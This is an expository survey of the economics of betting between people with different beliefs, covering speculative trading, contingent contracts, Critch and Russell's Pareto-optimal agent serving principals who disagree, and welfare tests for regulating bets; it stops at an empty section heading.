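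Harrison and Kreps assume that nobody can sell the share short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. Otherwise, their risk-neutral and very wealthy investors would make unlimited bets against each other. Each group is also certain of its own model, so no run of dividends will change its mind. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) instead lets traders learn from the dividends. While they learn, the price still rises above what the dividends justify, because an owner can hope to sell before opinions converge. Morris uses this to explain a puzzle about the prices of newly listed shares.

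*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) argues against the rationality of different priors by asking where they come from. Suppose one sister inherits a gene for optimism and the other doesn't. Which sister got the gene has nothing to do with whether a regulator will approve a product, so the optimistic sister can't treat her extra confidence as a sign that approval is likely.

Hanson makes this precise by imagining what a person would believe before learning which prior each person would get. The person's actual prior should match those earlier beliefs, updated on who got which prior. Anyone who meets this condition and still has an unusual prior must hold the strong belief that their own prior would have been different only in situations where the events themselves were more or less likely, and that other people's priors add no information to it. Two astronomers who disagree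 about whether the universe is finite can't meet the condition if they think nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe.

In Hanson's model, people can disagree about where their priors came from, so the argument doesn't rely on a common prior at an earlier stage. A person can escape the conclusion by claiming that their own prior had a more reliable origin, but Hanson thinks ordinary accounts of genes and upbringing rarely support such a claim. If the firm's seller suspects that her estimate is 80% because founders tend to be optimists, she has a reason to lower it, but Hanson's condition doesn't determine by how much.

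### How private information narrows the odds

Many real disagreements come from both different priors and different information. In the 1997 paper that gave the condition for a simple election bet, Morris works out what happens to the odds when people differ in both. Each person sees a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common if the event will happen. A person's odds are their probability that the event happens divided by their probability that it doesn't. A signal of *s* multiplies these odds by *s*/(1 − *s*), so a signal of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. Someone else sets the price of a ticket on the event, and the two people trade only if both accept.

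Each of them has to consider what signal the other must have seen to accept the bet, so they won't bet at any price unless the optimist's prior odds are more than four times the pessimist's. People with priors of 60% and 40% have odds of 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of only 2.25, so they won't bet. Without the signals, any price between 40 and 60 cents would have suited both.

The firm's seller and buyer put the probability at 80% and 30%, or odds of 4 and 0.43. These odds are far enough apart for a bet, but the range of acceptable prices is now much narrower than 30 to 80 cents. If each sees an uninformative signal of 0.5, Morris's equations imply that the firm's seller will pay at most 59 cents for the bet and the firm's buyer will accept no less than 55. The range narrows because each has to allow for what the other may have learned, even though neither has learned anything.

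The same caution creates a gap, similar to a bookmaker's margin, between the odds at which a person will bet for an event and the odds at which they will bet against it. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely, but suspects that the other side knows more, will buy the ticket only at some way below 80 cents and sell it only at some way above. At prices in between, they will do neither.

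Morris proves that the gap has this simple form when signals vary smoothly. With only a few possible signals, a buyer may accept one price but refuse a lower one. In another of Morris's examples, the first person's initial estimate is 5/6 and the second's is 1/2, and each sees a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. Suppose the first person sees a bad signal, which lowers their estimate to 71%. At 70 cents, the second person would sell whatever signal they had seen, so the first learns nothing from the offer and buys. At 60 cents, the second person would sell only after a bad signal, so the offer lowers the first person's estimate to 56% and they refuse. They would buy at 55 cents.

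Morris suggests that this kind of suspicion explains much of people's reluctance to bet when they don't know the true probability. Suspicion doesn't explain all of the reluctance, because many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even when they can choose the colour and nobody can use the offer to exploit them. Morris's explanation is that they are applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often does know something.

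### Deals that survive the suspicion

Ana and Ben had no reason to trade except the hope of winning. Suppose instead that Ben already owned the ticket, disliked risk, and valued an even chance of $1 at 35 cents. Once both had worked out that the roll was 1 or 2, they would agree about the odds, but he would still sell for 40 cents and Ana, who doesn't mind the risk, would still buy.

The farmer's drought policy still makes sense for the same reason, though the farmer's eagerness for cover might be a sign that the wells are low. The insurer can raise its estimate of the chance of drought from 10% to 12.5% before the policy stops being worthwhile. Because there is a gain from sharing risk, the trade can withstand some suspicion, unlike a pure bet between people with a common prior. Similarly, the patient partner needn't worry about the other's eagerness for early money, provided it comes from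 a shortage of cash and not from doubts about next year's income.

Under Contract A for the sale of the firm, both sides gain either way, so nothing either side might infer about the regulator could turn the deal into a loss.

The same approach can work when the private information is about the parties themselves, if it can be checked by the time they have to carry out the contract. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives the example of a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier dividing the profits from a new machine. The supplier knows whether its new chip will be ready in time, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be new. Each thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the other will have new hardware. Both will learn what hardware the other has when production starts, so they can agree now on payments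 for all four combinations. The table shows the total profit and three ways of setting the supplier's share, in millions of dollars.

| Components and chip | Total profit | One-third of profit | Harsanyi and Selten's solution | Myerson's solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old components, old chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old components, new chip | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New components, old chip | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
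| New components, new chip | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Under a standard bargaining formula, the supplier gets a third of the profit once everything is known. But this exposes the risk-averse supplier to uncertainty about the manufacturer's components. A supplier with an old chip would receive either $3 million or $4 million, and would prefer a certain $3.5 million. The solution adapted from the economist Roger Myerson gives the supplier that certainty, and the risk-neutral manufacturer still expects to earn $8 million. The supplier also still earns more for a new chip than for an old one, whereas under the solution of Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten it receives $4 million either way.

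De Clippel and colleagues model a negotiation to see which contract the parties might reach. Each side proposes a full set of payments, then either accepts the other's terms or insists on its own. Insisting risks ending with no deal. They study equilibria in which both sides are conciliatory, as that risk shrinks towards zero. Under fairly mild conditions, every efficient outcome reached this way is a Myerson solution. The findings extend to parties with different priors.

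In many models of bargaining, each side can threaten to draw the worst conclusion from an unexpected proposal, so almost any outcome is possible. Here a party can weaken that threat by proposing terms that the other side would accept in every combination. Those terms work only if someone can check which chip was ready. Otherwise, a supplier with an old chip would claim to have a new one, and the contract would have to give the supplier a reason to tell the truth.

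## One agent serving principals who disagree

The laptop manufacturer and the chip supplier had only four combinations of hardware to plan for. Two parties who hire a manager for a joint venture, or buy a household robot together, can't agree in advance on a payment for every possible outcome, so they have to agree on how the manager or robot, their agent, will weigh their interests when it makes decisions for them. Economists call the parties the agent's *principals*.

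AI systems increasingly work for several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's actions can then help some users and harm others. Yet the interfaces it covers still put everyone's messages into a single user role. The stakes could be much higher for two countries considering sharing a powerful AI system. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) warns that if they can't agree on how the system should act, they may race to build separate ones.

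### When the principals share the same beliefs

A *policy* is a complete plan for what the agent will do after each possible series of observations. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch explained that this standard is appealing because if a policy misses a chance to help one principal without hurting the other, that principal may reject a deal that could have suited both.

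John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such an agent must do when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the conditions. Each principal ranks gambles by expected utility, the agent does too, and the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the principals are. The agent must then rank options by a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, which for Alice and Bob is

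*w*ᴬ*U*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ*U*ᴮ

The weights stay the same whatever the agent sees or does. If the agent also has to prefer whatever all the principals prefer, the weights can't be negative.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A policy that serves Alice as well as possible and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal, as Critch points out, but Bob would never agree to it. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and each must end up with more than they could get alone.

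### The cake bet

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when the principals have different priors. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

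An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

No fixed pair of weights produces it. The colour doesn't change how much anyone enjoys the cake, so a robot with fixed weights faces the same choice after red as after green. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake. If she has less than one-third, Bob gets it all, and in between they split it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but then one principal would expect at most 20.

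Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must judge how well an action serves each principal by that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.45 and 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. This shift in the weights doesn't always change the decision. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would still split it.

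### Why the weights have to shift

The proof starts by allowing the robot to choose at random between policies before it does anything else. Any average of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is then achievable too. On a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the achievable pairs form a shape with no dents. Each Pareto-optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, and therefore maximizes

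*w*ᴬ*E*ᴬ[*U*ᴬ] + *w*ᴮ*E*ᴮ[*U*ᴮ]

for some pair of weights. *E*ᴬ is an average using Alice's probabilities, and *E*ᴮ is an average using Bob's. The weights are fixed here, but they apply to whole policies judged in advance.

A single owner would value policies in the same way if they believed that someone tossed a weighted coin before the robot started. With probability *w*ᴬ, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability *w*ᴮ, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The owner's expected utility from any policy equals the sum above, so the owner's best policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob, provided both weights are above zero.

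The imaginary owner can't see the coin but can learn about it from the robot's observations. After observations *o*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin chose Alice's world:

*w*ᴬ*P*ᴬ(*o*) ÷ [*w*ᴬ*P*ᴬ(*o*) + *w*ᴮ*P*ᴮ(*o*)]

This is Alice's new weight. *P*ᴬ(*o*) is the probability she gave to the observations, taking the robot's own actions as given, so she gains nothing by predicting what the robot will do. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, *P*ᴬ(*o*) and *P*ᴮ(*o*) are always equal, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's rule.

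The coin is a fiction that links the factual question of how the world works to the question of whose interests should count. Critch suggests that a person implicitly acting for a mixture of outlooks might feel that observing the world answers a moral question.

The shifting weights also explain how the robot avoids an older impossibility result. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), economists had already shown that a group whose members have different beliefs can't respect every unanimous preference and also maximize expected utility with one set of probabilities, unless one member dictates. The robot can respect Alice and Bob's shared preference because how much it values an outcome depends on the situation. For example, it values cake for Alice more after seeing red.

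### A division in proportion to the forecasts

The cake went entirely to one person because the robot had only three options. Suppose instead that it can divide $100 in any proportion after seeing the colour, and that each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they receive. If Alice's current weight is *w*, the robot chooses her share *x* to maximize *w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *w*. With equal starting weights, each person's share is proportional to the probability they gave to the colour the robot saw.

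After one red cake, Alice gets $90 and Bob gets $10. If the robot sees two cakes before dividing the money, and both people think the colours are independent, Alice gives two reds a probability of 0.81 and Bob gives them 0.01. If both cakes are red, she then gets about $98.80 and he gets about $1.20. Even with one cake, each person values the plan in advance as much as a sure $72, although there is only $100 to divide.

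They would reach the same division by betting with each other under the Kelly criterion. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that such bettors redistribute their wealth exactly as Bayes' rule redistributes probability. If Alice and Bob start with $50 each and bet at even odds, each stakes $40. If the first cake is red, Alice then has $90 and Bob has $10. For the second cake, a ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red costs 82 cents, the average of their probabilities weighted by their money. If that cake is also red, Alice ends up with $98.80.

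A principal can win nearly everything with a poor forecast if the other's is worse. Suppose the robot sees ten cakes, of which Alice expected nine to be red and Bob expected one. If six are red, Alice still gets $98.80. This happens because neither of them revises their forecast in response to the cakes. If they did, and came to agree, the weights would stop changing.

Economists have found a similar process in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors determine whether a consumer's share vanishes in the long run.

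### Knowing what the other side believes

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of their differing beliefs and that neither wants to revise their own. Aumann's theorem would rule this out if Alice and Bob had a common prior. Critch doubts the assumption is realistic even for people with different priors. He gave Filan the example of two people arguing about whether AI systems should respect privacy. They might narrow the argument down to whether a loss of privacy would leave people distressed, without noticing that they mean different things by "distressed".

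Bob may also know something that Alice doesn't, perhaps from talking to the baker. Critch suggests Alice might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for the information, but the theorem doesn't cover that negotiation.

The robot also needs to know both principals' beliefs. In the NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later paper on the theorem, one reviewer doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the rule would prevent cheating, because principals gain from supplying a model that predicts well.

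In the $100 example, they can still gain by lying. If Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red, Alice does best to report about 63% instead of 90%. She then gets $86 after a red cake and $29 after a green one, which is $4 less in the case she thinks is likely and $19 more in the other. She values this plan at $77 instead of $72, while Bob values it at only $60. If Bob also misreports, they settle at reports of 75% for the colour each expects, and each values the result at $67, less than the $72 they would have had if both had told the truth.

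Misreporting is a common problem when people share risks or trade on their beliefs. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) finds that the parties misreport their beliefs whenever there is a real trade to be made. In the market model of *Diverse Beliefs* (2010), false reports never make everyone better off and can make everyone worse off.

Principals can misstate what they want as well as what they believe. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people work and then acts to increase their total payoff. People reveal their true preferences by how they work if they have to earn a large enough part of their reward that way. The robot can learn preferences from this, but Alice and Bob could still lie about the colour they expect even if they both want cake.

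### When the loser wants to leave

Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob gets nothing from the policy he agreed to, so he would rather cancel it and demand half the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties are willing to uphold it after its implicit bets are settled.

Desai, Critch and Russell simulated the problem on a small scale in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). An agent moves around a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each principal. The first principal believes that every move works as intended. The second believes that one move in five slips in the wrong direction, as if the grid were a frozen lake. The agent starts with a weight for each belief and updates the weights as it moves.

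When every move worked, the agent started towards the second principal's goal, then turned towards the first's after eight moves. The first principal was certain that every move would work, while the second expected one in five to slip and so gave eight straight successes a probability of only 17%. The first principal's weight had therefore grown sixfold relative to the second's. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so their weight fell permanently to zero.

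At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations to estimate how much reward the losing principal would still expect under its own beliefs. The second principal's expected reward fell sharply when the agent changed direction, and the first principal's collapsed after the first slip. The researchers point out that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. Their principals could not leave, so the simulation shows when the temptation arises but not how it would affect the agreement.

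If the principals expect this temptation, they can agree to a smaller bet. Suppose that either Alice or Bob could walk away after seeing the colour and keep $30 of the $100. The robot would have to give the loser at least $30, so the best plan would be a 70–30 division. Each would value this plan at about $64 in advance, which is less than the $72 possible with a binding commitment but more than $50.

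### Observations that a principal can rig

The weights depend on what the agent observes, which may differ from what is true. In Critch's original version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree only about what tint the robot's sensors will detect. Alice could win the whole cake by shining a red lamp on it.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principals take no actions once the robot starts. Critch and Russell leave modeling principals who keep some control to later work. If Bob knows about the lamp beforehand, he will also expect the robot to see red, and there will be nothing to bet on. Otherwise, he will agree to a bet he has almost no chance of winning.

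### Other ways to combine the principals' views

Differences in patience can also require the weights to change. Pitis describes an agent with two goals, which could belong to one person or two. Play is worth 0.5 each period and loses half its value with each period of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. At the start, the best plan is to play once and then work forever. But an agent that recalculates each period with the same weights will always play now and plan to work later. To stick to the original plan, it has to raise the weight of work relative to play by a factor of 1.8 each period. Unlike the weights in the cake bet, these change on a schedule that everyone can know in advance.

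Other researchers have questioned whether an agent should honour a shared preference that rests on conflicting beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires a group to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree on all the probabilities. Under these and some technical conditions, the group must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted geometric average of their probabilities. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's robot would put the chance of red at 50% and split the cake whatever its colour, so each would get 20 and lose the chance to bet.

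In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato counts only preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more. The result is again a weighted sum of utilities.

Critch told Filan that the theorem was partly a negative result and that he wasn't recommending its rule. A long-running system would settle a small bet at every step, so people with inaccurate beliefs could sign up eagerly and then steadily lose influence over it. He saw a trade-off between fairness and getting people to cooperate, and hoped that institutions sharing an AI system would first share their information. Pitis also favours bringing the principals' beliefs together, because the bargain can be wasteful when the agent knows more than they do. A robot that already knew the cake was red would still have to give all of it to Alice, for a total utility of 30, even though an even split would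 produce 40.

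## Whether a bet creates value or only the expectation of it

Alice and Bob both preferred betting on the cake's colour to splitting the cake, although splitting it would have given them more total utility. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson made a similarly flawed bet about what was inside a pillow. In the version told in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2012), Stiglitz is 90% sure that the filling is natural down, Wilson is 90% sure that it is synthetic, and the loser will pay the winner $100. They can find out who is right only by cutting the pillow open, which ruins it, so they agree to share the $50 cost of a new one.

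Each man expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 − $25 = $55. Together they are certain to lose $50, because the $100 only moves from one to the other. In the paper's 2014 version, the winner pays for the new pillow and each man expects to gain $35, but their combined loss is still $50.

### The argument from consent

Economists usually defend such a bet by pointing out that both parties chose it. The bet is an ex ante Pareto improvement, so stopping it would leave both men worse off by their own estimates. This defence assumes that a person's own probabilities are the right ones for measuring how well off a bet makes them, and that the bet harms nobody else.

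Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, question the first assumption by comparing a bet with a swap between two people, one of whom prefers apples and the other bananas. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds, and Bill thinks it is one-third. The fruit traders could both still gain if they had to give up a slice of the apple to make the swap. But if Ann and Bill had to pay a fee to bet, at least one of them would lose on average, whatever the true probability.

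Philippe Mongin called Ann and Bill's kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. They support the same trade for reasons that can't both be correct.

Risk aversion makes people bet less, but it won't by itself stop them from making such bets. According to *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026), if people start with riskless wealth, whether they can find a mutually attractive trade depends only on their probabilities, not on their utility functions. Vague beliefs, however, can prevent bets. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* cites results for people who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable one. If there is no overall risk to share, no bet will appeal to all of them if and only if at least one probability is plausible to everyone. For example, if Stiglitz thought the chance that the pillow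 contained down was between 40% and 90%, and Wilson thought it was between 10% and 60%, they wouldn't bet, because both would find anything from 40% to 60% plausible.

Approving only trades between people who agree on the probabilities would not be a reliable remedy, because agreement can mislead too. People can agree without having pooled what they know, like the two who each saw one of two tossed coins. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato named *complementary ignorance*. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians share the same range of probabilities and still reach a spurious consensus.

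The remedy would also forbid useful deals. Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that will be worth $10 million or nothing. She puts its chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own savings. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, puts it at 30%. He offers the $1 million in return for half of any profit. They disagree about the odds, but that isn't why they make the deal.

### No-betting Pareto dominance

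Gilboa and colleagues designed a test that Agnes and Barry's deal would pass and Ann and Bill's bet would fail. Let *g* be the parties' current arrangement and *f* the proposed one. Then *f* *no-betting Pareto dominates* *g* if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone affected by the change prefers *f*, judging by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities *p*₀ for which ∑ₛ *p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) > ∑ₛ *p*₀(*s*)*u*ᵢ(*g*(*s*)) for every affected person *i*. Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes and *u*ᵢ is that person's utility.

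In words, some single belief would make the change good for all of them if they all held it. Nobody has to hold that belief, and it doesn't have to lie between the beliefs they do hold. Barry would either gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so the deal is good for him if the chance of success is above about 18%. Agnes can't lose, so any probability above about 18% justifies the deal for both.

The pillow bet fails the second condition. Whatever chance of down the two men shared, their expected gains would add up to −$50, so at least one would be negative. Gilboa and colleagues prove that every pure bet, in which people with riskless wealth only move money among themselves, fails the condition too. They also show that a trade fails it exactly when a bookmaker who saw the parties accept the trade could design, without knowing their probabilities, a further bet that they would take from any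 riskless position.

The second condition depends on the parties' utilities but not on their beliefs, so nobody would have to argue about what the parties really believed. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a merger or financial deal for a list of possible outcomes, their positions before and after, and one belief under which nobody loses. The regulator would supply a set of standard utility functions, perhaps with more risk aversion for a pension fund than for a hedge fund.

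But a bet can pass if the parties attach it to a useful trade. Contract B, for the firm awaiting a regulator's decision, combined a sale worth $10 million in every state with an even-odds bet of $15 million. The table shows what risk-neutral parties would expect to gain, compared with no sale, if they shared a belief about approval.

| Shared chance of approval | Seller's expected gain ($ million) | Buyer's expected gain ($ million) |
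| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −1 | 11 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 14 | −4 |

At 50%, each gains $5 million, so contract B passes. It would also pass at any other belief between one-third and two-thirds. The contract would still pass if the parties added a $1 billion bet to the sale, because at 50% an even-odds bet of any size is worth nothing to either side.

The result changes if contract B is compared with contract A. Moving from A to B adds only the bet, and there is no shared belief under which both sides gain from it. A regulator could detect the bet this way, but only by working out that the parties could have made the sale without it. Gilboa and colleagues designed the test to be permissive, so a trade fails only when no shared belief could justify it. That a trade passes is therefore little evidence of why the parties want it.

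Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires every party to gain under every party's belief. Contract B fails it at both ends of the table. Contract A passes, since each side gains $5 million at any probability. The test still allows some betting. The seller and buyer could add an even-odds bet of up to about $8.3 million to contract A, because each side's gain from the sale would cover the loss that the other expects it to make on the bet.

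Under the unanimity test, the regulator now has to know what the parties believe, and they could lie. The test also excludes some ordinary investments. In one of Gayer and colleagues' examples, an entrepreneur named Ada will have to work 16 hours a day for three years to build her company. She puts its chance of success at 90%. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%, which he thinks is high enough to justify investing his money but not to justify her three years of work. Their deal therefore fails the unanimity test, although it passes the no-betting test.

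### Belief-neutral efficiency

The no-betting test doesn't count the pillow bet as an improvement on leaving the pillow alone, but it doesn't count the bet as worse either, because each man prefers to bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a standard by which the bet is worse. They imagine a planner who knows that somebody's belief is distorted, perhaps by overconfidence, but doesn't know whose. The planner treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. For the pillow, that means every probability from 10% to 90% that the filling is down.

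The standard has two versions. The first adds up people's utilities with a fixed formula. One arrangement is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights and no risk aversion, the pillow bet lowers the total by $50 under every reasonable belief, so not betting is superior.

The second definition doesn't need a formula for adding up utilities. An arrangement is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, with everyone's utility judged by that same belief. It is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief. The better alternative can differ between beliefs. At Stiglitz's 90%, the bet moves $80 from Wilson to him on average and wastes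 a pillow, so both would be better off if Wilson gave him $80 instead. At Wilson's 10%, both would be better off if Stiglitz gave Wilson $80. The bet is therefore belief-neutral inefficient, even though neither man would agree to pay the other.

The two approaches also differ in which beliefs count. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart each invest 2 units of income in a project. It returns 3 units to only Abigail in the first state, 3 to only Bart in the second, and 4 to each in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The investment passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain if all three states were equally likely. But under any average of their actual beliefs, together they invest 4 units and get back 3. The choice between the approaches here depends on how seriously one takes the third state, which both investors have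 ruled out. Gilboa and colleagues take it seriously because if one person must be wrong, both might be.

Some bets have no belief-neutral ranking. Suppose Wilson were 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous, and that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. The bet would then have an expected value of $85 under Wilson's beliefs and -$35 under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to interfere in such cases.

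Contract B shows another limit of the belief-neutral standard. If the seller and buyer are risk-neutral, contract B adds $10 million to their total wealth whatever the regulator decides, as contract A does, so it is belief-neutral efficient. A bet that is free to settle only moves money between the parties, so by this standard it is harmful only if one of them minds the risk.

The standard is harder to meet when the parties are risk-averse. If the seller and buyer were equally risk-averse, only $40 million of the price should depend on approval under any shared belief, so both contracts are inefficient. But if both are only slightly risk-averse, the seller, who expects approval, would want at least $42 million up front to accept that contract, and the buyer would pay no more than $32 million. A planner who insisted on the efficient contract would leave the firm unsold and lose the $10 million.

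### The case for leaving bettors alone

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, the finance professor Darrell Duffie (2014) doubts that the state should stop two investors from trading if they know that they disagree, know that this is their only reason to trade, and harm nobody else. Most people thinking that one of them is wrong isn't enough reason to stop the trade. An investor who sells because the market looks like a bubble also disagrees with most people, and a rule against mistaken trades could stop that investor from acting on this view. Duffie is more open to protecting gambling addicts with a demonstrable neurological condition.

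Duffie also argues that choices alone can't separate beliefs from tastes. The firm's buyer puts the chance of approval at 30%. Someone who put it at 50%, but found a dollar after a rejection 7/3 times as valuable as a dollar after an approval, would accept exactly the same bets. That person might have other investments that a rejection would hurt, which would make the bet insurance. Regulators would have to decide which kind of buyer they faced, and the buyer would have a strong incentive to claim to be hedging.

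Gilboa and colleagues answer the philosophical half of this argument by pointing out that choices are not the only evidence about beliefs. Someone planning to retire to Greenland in twenty years might ask a climate scientist how warm it will be, but wouldn't ask an expert whether to like warm weather. This is a good reason to treat beliefs and tastes differently in principle, but it doesn't help a regulator work out why a particular bank bought an option.

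Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, turn the defence into a theorem. Their regulator knows the parties' utilities and beliefs but has no information about the true probabilities. They propose three conditions:

- The regulator approves any trade that the parties want if they all have the same beliefs.
- If the regulator approves several unrelated trades, each among people who share a belief, it also approves them as a package.
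- If it approves a package of two unrelated trades, it also approves either one alone.

The only policy that meets all three is laissez-faire, which means approving every trade that the parties want.

Ann and Bill's bet on oil shows why. Suppose there are two more people, Cai and Djal, who both dislike risk. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal will have the reverse. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and Djal shares Bill's. Ann insures Cai by paying $1 if oil is cheap and collecting $1 if it is expensive, and Bill insures Djal with the payments reversed. The regulator has to approve each deal, and then has to approve the two together. But the two deals leave everyone with the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. The regulator has therefore also approved those two trades as a package, and under the third condition it has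 to approve Ann and Bill's bet on its own.

The no-betting and unanimity tests violate the second condition. No single belief implies that Ann and Bill both gain, even when each trades with someone who agrees with them, so the package fails these tests. Crès and Tvede show that Brunnermeier and colleagues' welfare test can also violate the third condition.

One can reasonably reject the third condition, however. When Ann trades with Cai, she insures Cai by taking on risk. If Cai and Djal leave and Ann bets with Bill, she takes the same risk but nobody gets any insurance. Crès and Tvede reply that who trades with whom is only a matter of a clearing house's accounts. That may be true on an anonymous exchange, but Stiglitz and Wilson knew whom they were betting against, and so would anyone they asked for permission.

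Crès and Tvede raise an objection to the second condition themselves. Suppose a pink pill will either save two people's lives or kill them, and the two have opposite beliefs about which. A regulator who hears from only one of them can only let that person try, but after hearing from both, the regulator knows that one of them is about to die. Crès and Tvede answer that religious believers and atheists are in much the same position, since no probability that God exists could justify both ways of living, and few people would want the state to intervene.

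Bets can also produce information. The pillow's owners learned nothing useful by cutting it open, but in the poisonous version the discovery could be worth more than the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the same benefit in markets. If traders agreed on everything except their private information, they would gather too little of it, because others could learn it from the price without doing the research. Traders who expect to beat each other have an extra reason to do research, and people who use the market for insurance can benefit from the results.

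Eric Posner and Glen Weyl want an agency to approve new financial products only if people are likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling, but they would allow trading that gathers useful information. Duffie doubts that an agency could identify such trading. Economists still disagree about policy, and Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note proposals that range from subsidies for gathering information to taxes on transactions. The benefit from information also depends on the bet. The bet inside contract B would reveal little about the firm's product, because the regulator was going to announce its decision anyway.

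### Pseudo-wealth

Duffie sets aside harm to third parties in his argument, but Stiglitz has helped develop a theory of how bets can cause it. In *Pseudo-wealth Fluctuations and Aggregate Demand Effects*, Guzman and Stiglitz (2015) define *pseudo-wealth* as the amount by which the total wealth people expect to have exceeds what society can have. In contract B, pseudo-wealth is the $15 million speculative gain.

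Guzman and Stiglitz model a small country in which two groups disagree about the chance of a rare event that has no effect on what the country can produce. Each group expects to win its bets with the other, so both feel richer. They spend more, work less and borrow from abroad. If the event happens, it can't happen again, so the betting stops and the pseudo-wealth, the winnings both groups expected from future bets, disappears. The losers cut their spending and look for more work. The winners do the opposite, but not by enough to offset the losers' response.

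Demand for goods that can't be exported therefore falls just as people want to work more. Export industries can't hire all of them because the amount of land limits production. Wages fall, which reduces spending again. The winners can end up worse off than if there had been no betting market. Someone who refused to bet would still suffer the wage cut.

Bets also make incomes riskier, which encourages saving, and the result holds only if the feeling of wealth outweighs this effect. In one standard family of utility functions, this happens only if people are not very risk-averse. The square-root utility of the farmer who bought drought insurance would meet this condition, but logarithmic utility would not.

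The market in this model can still be efficient when judged by people's own beliefs. But taxing or banning bets, combined with suitable payments, could make both groups better off when judged by any weighted average of those beliefs. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) uses a different criterion and also finds circumstances in which borrowing limits, transaction costs or a narrower choice of investments would help.

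### Lawsuits that would otherwise settle

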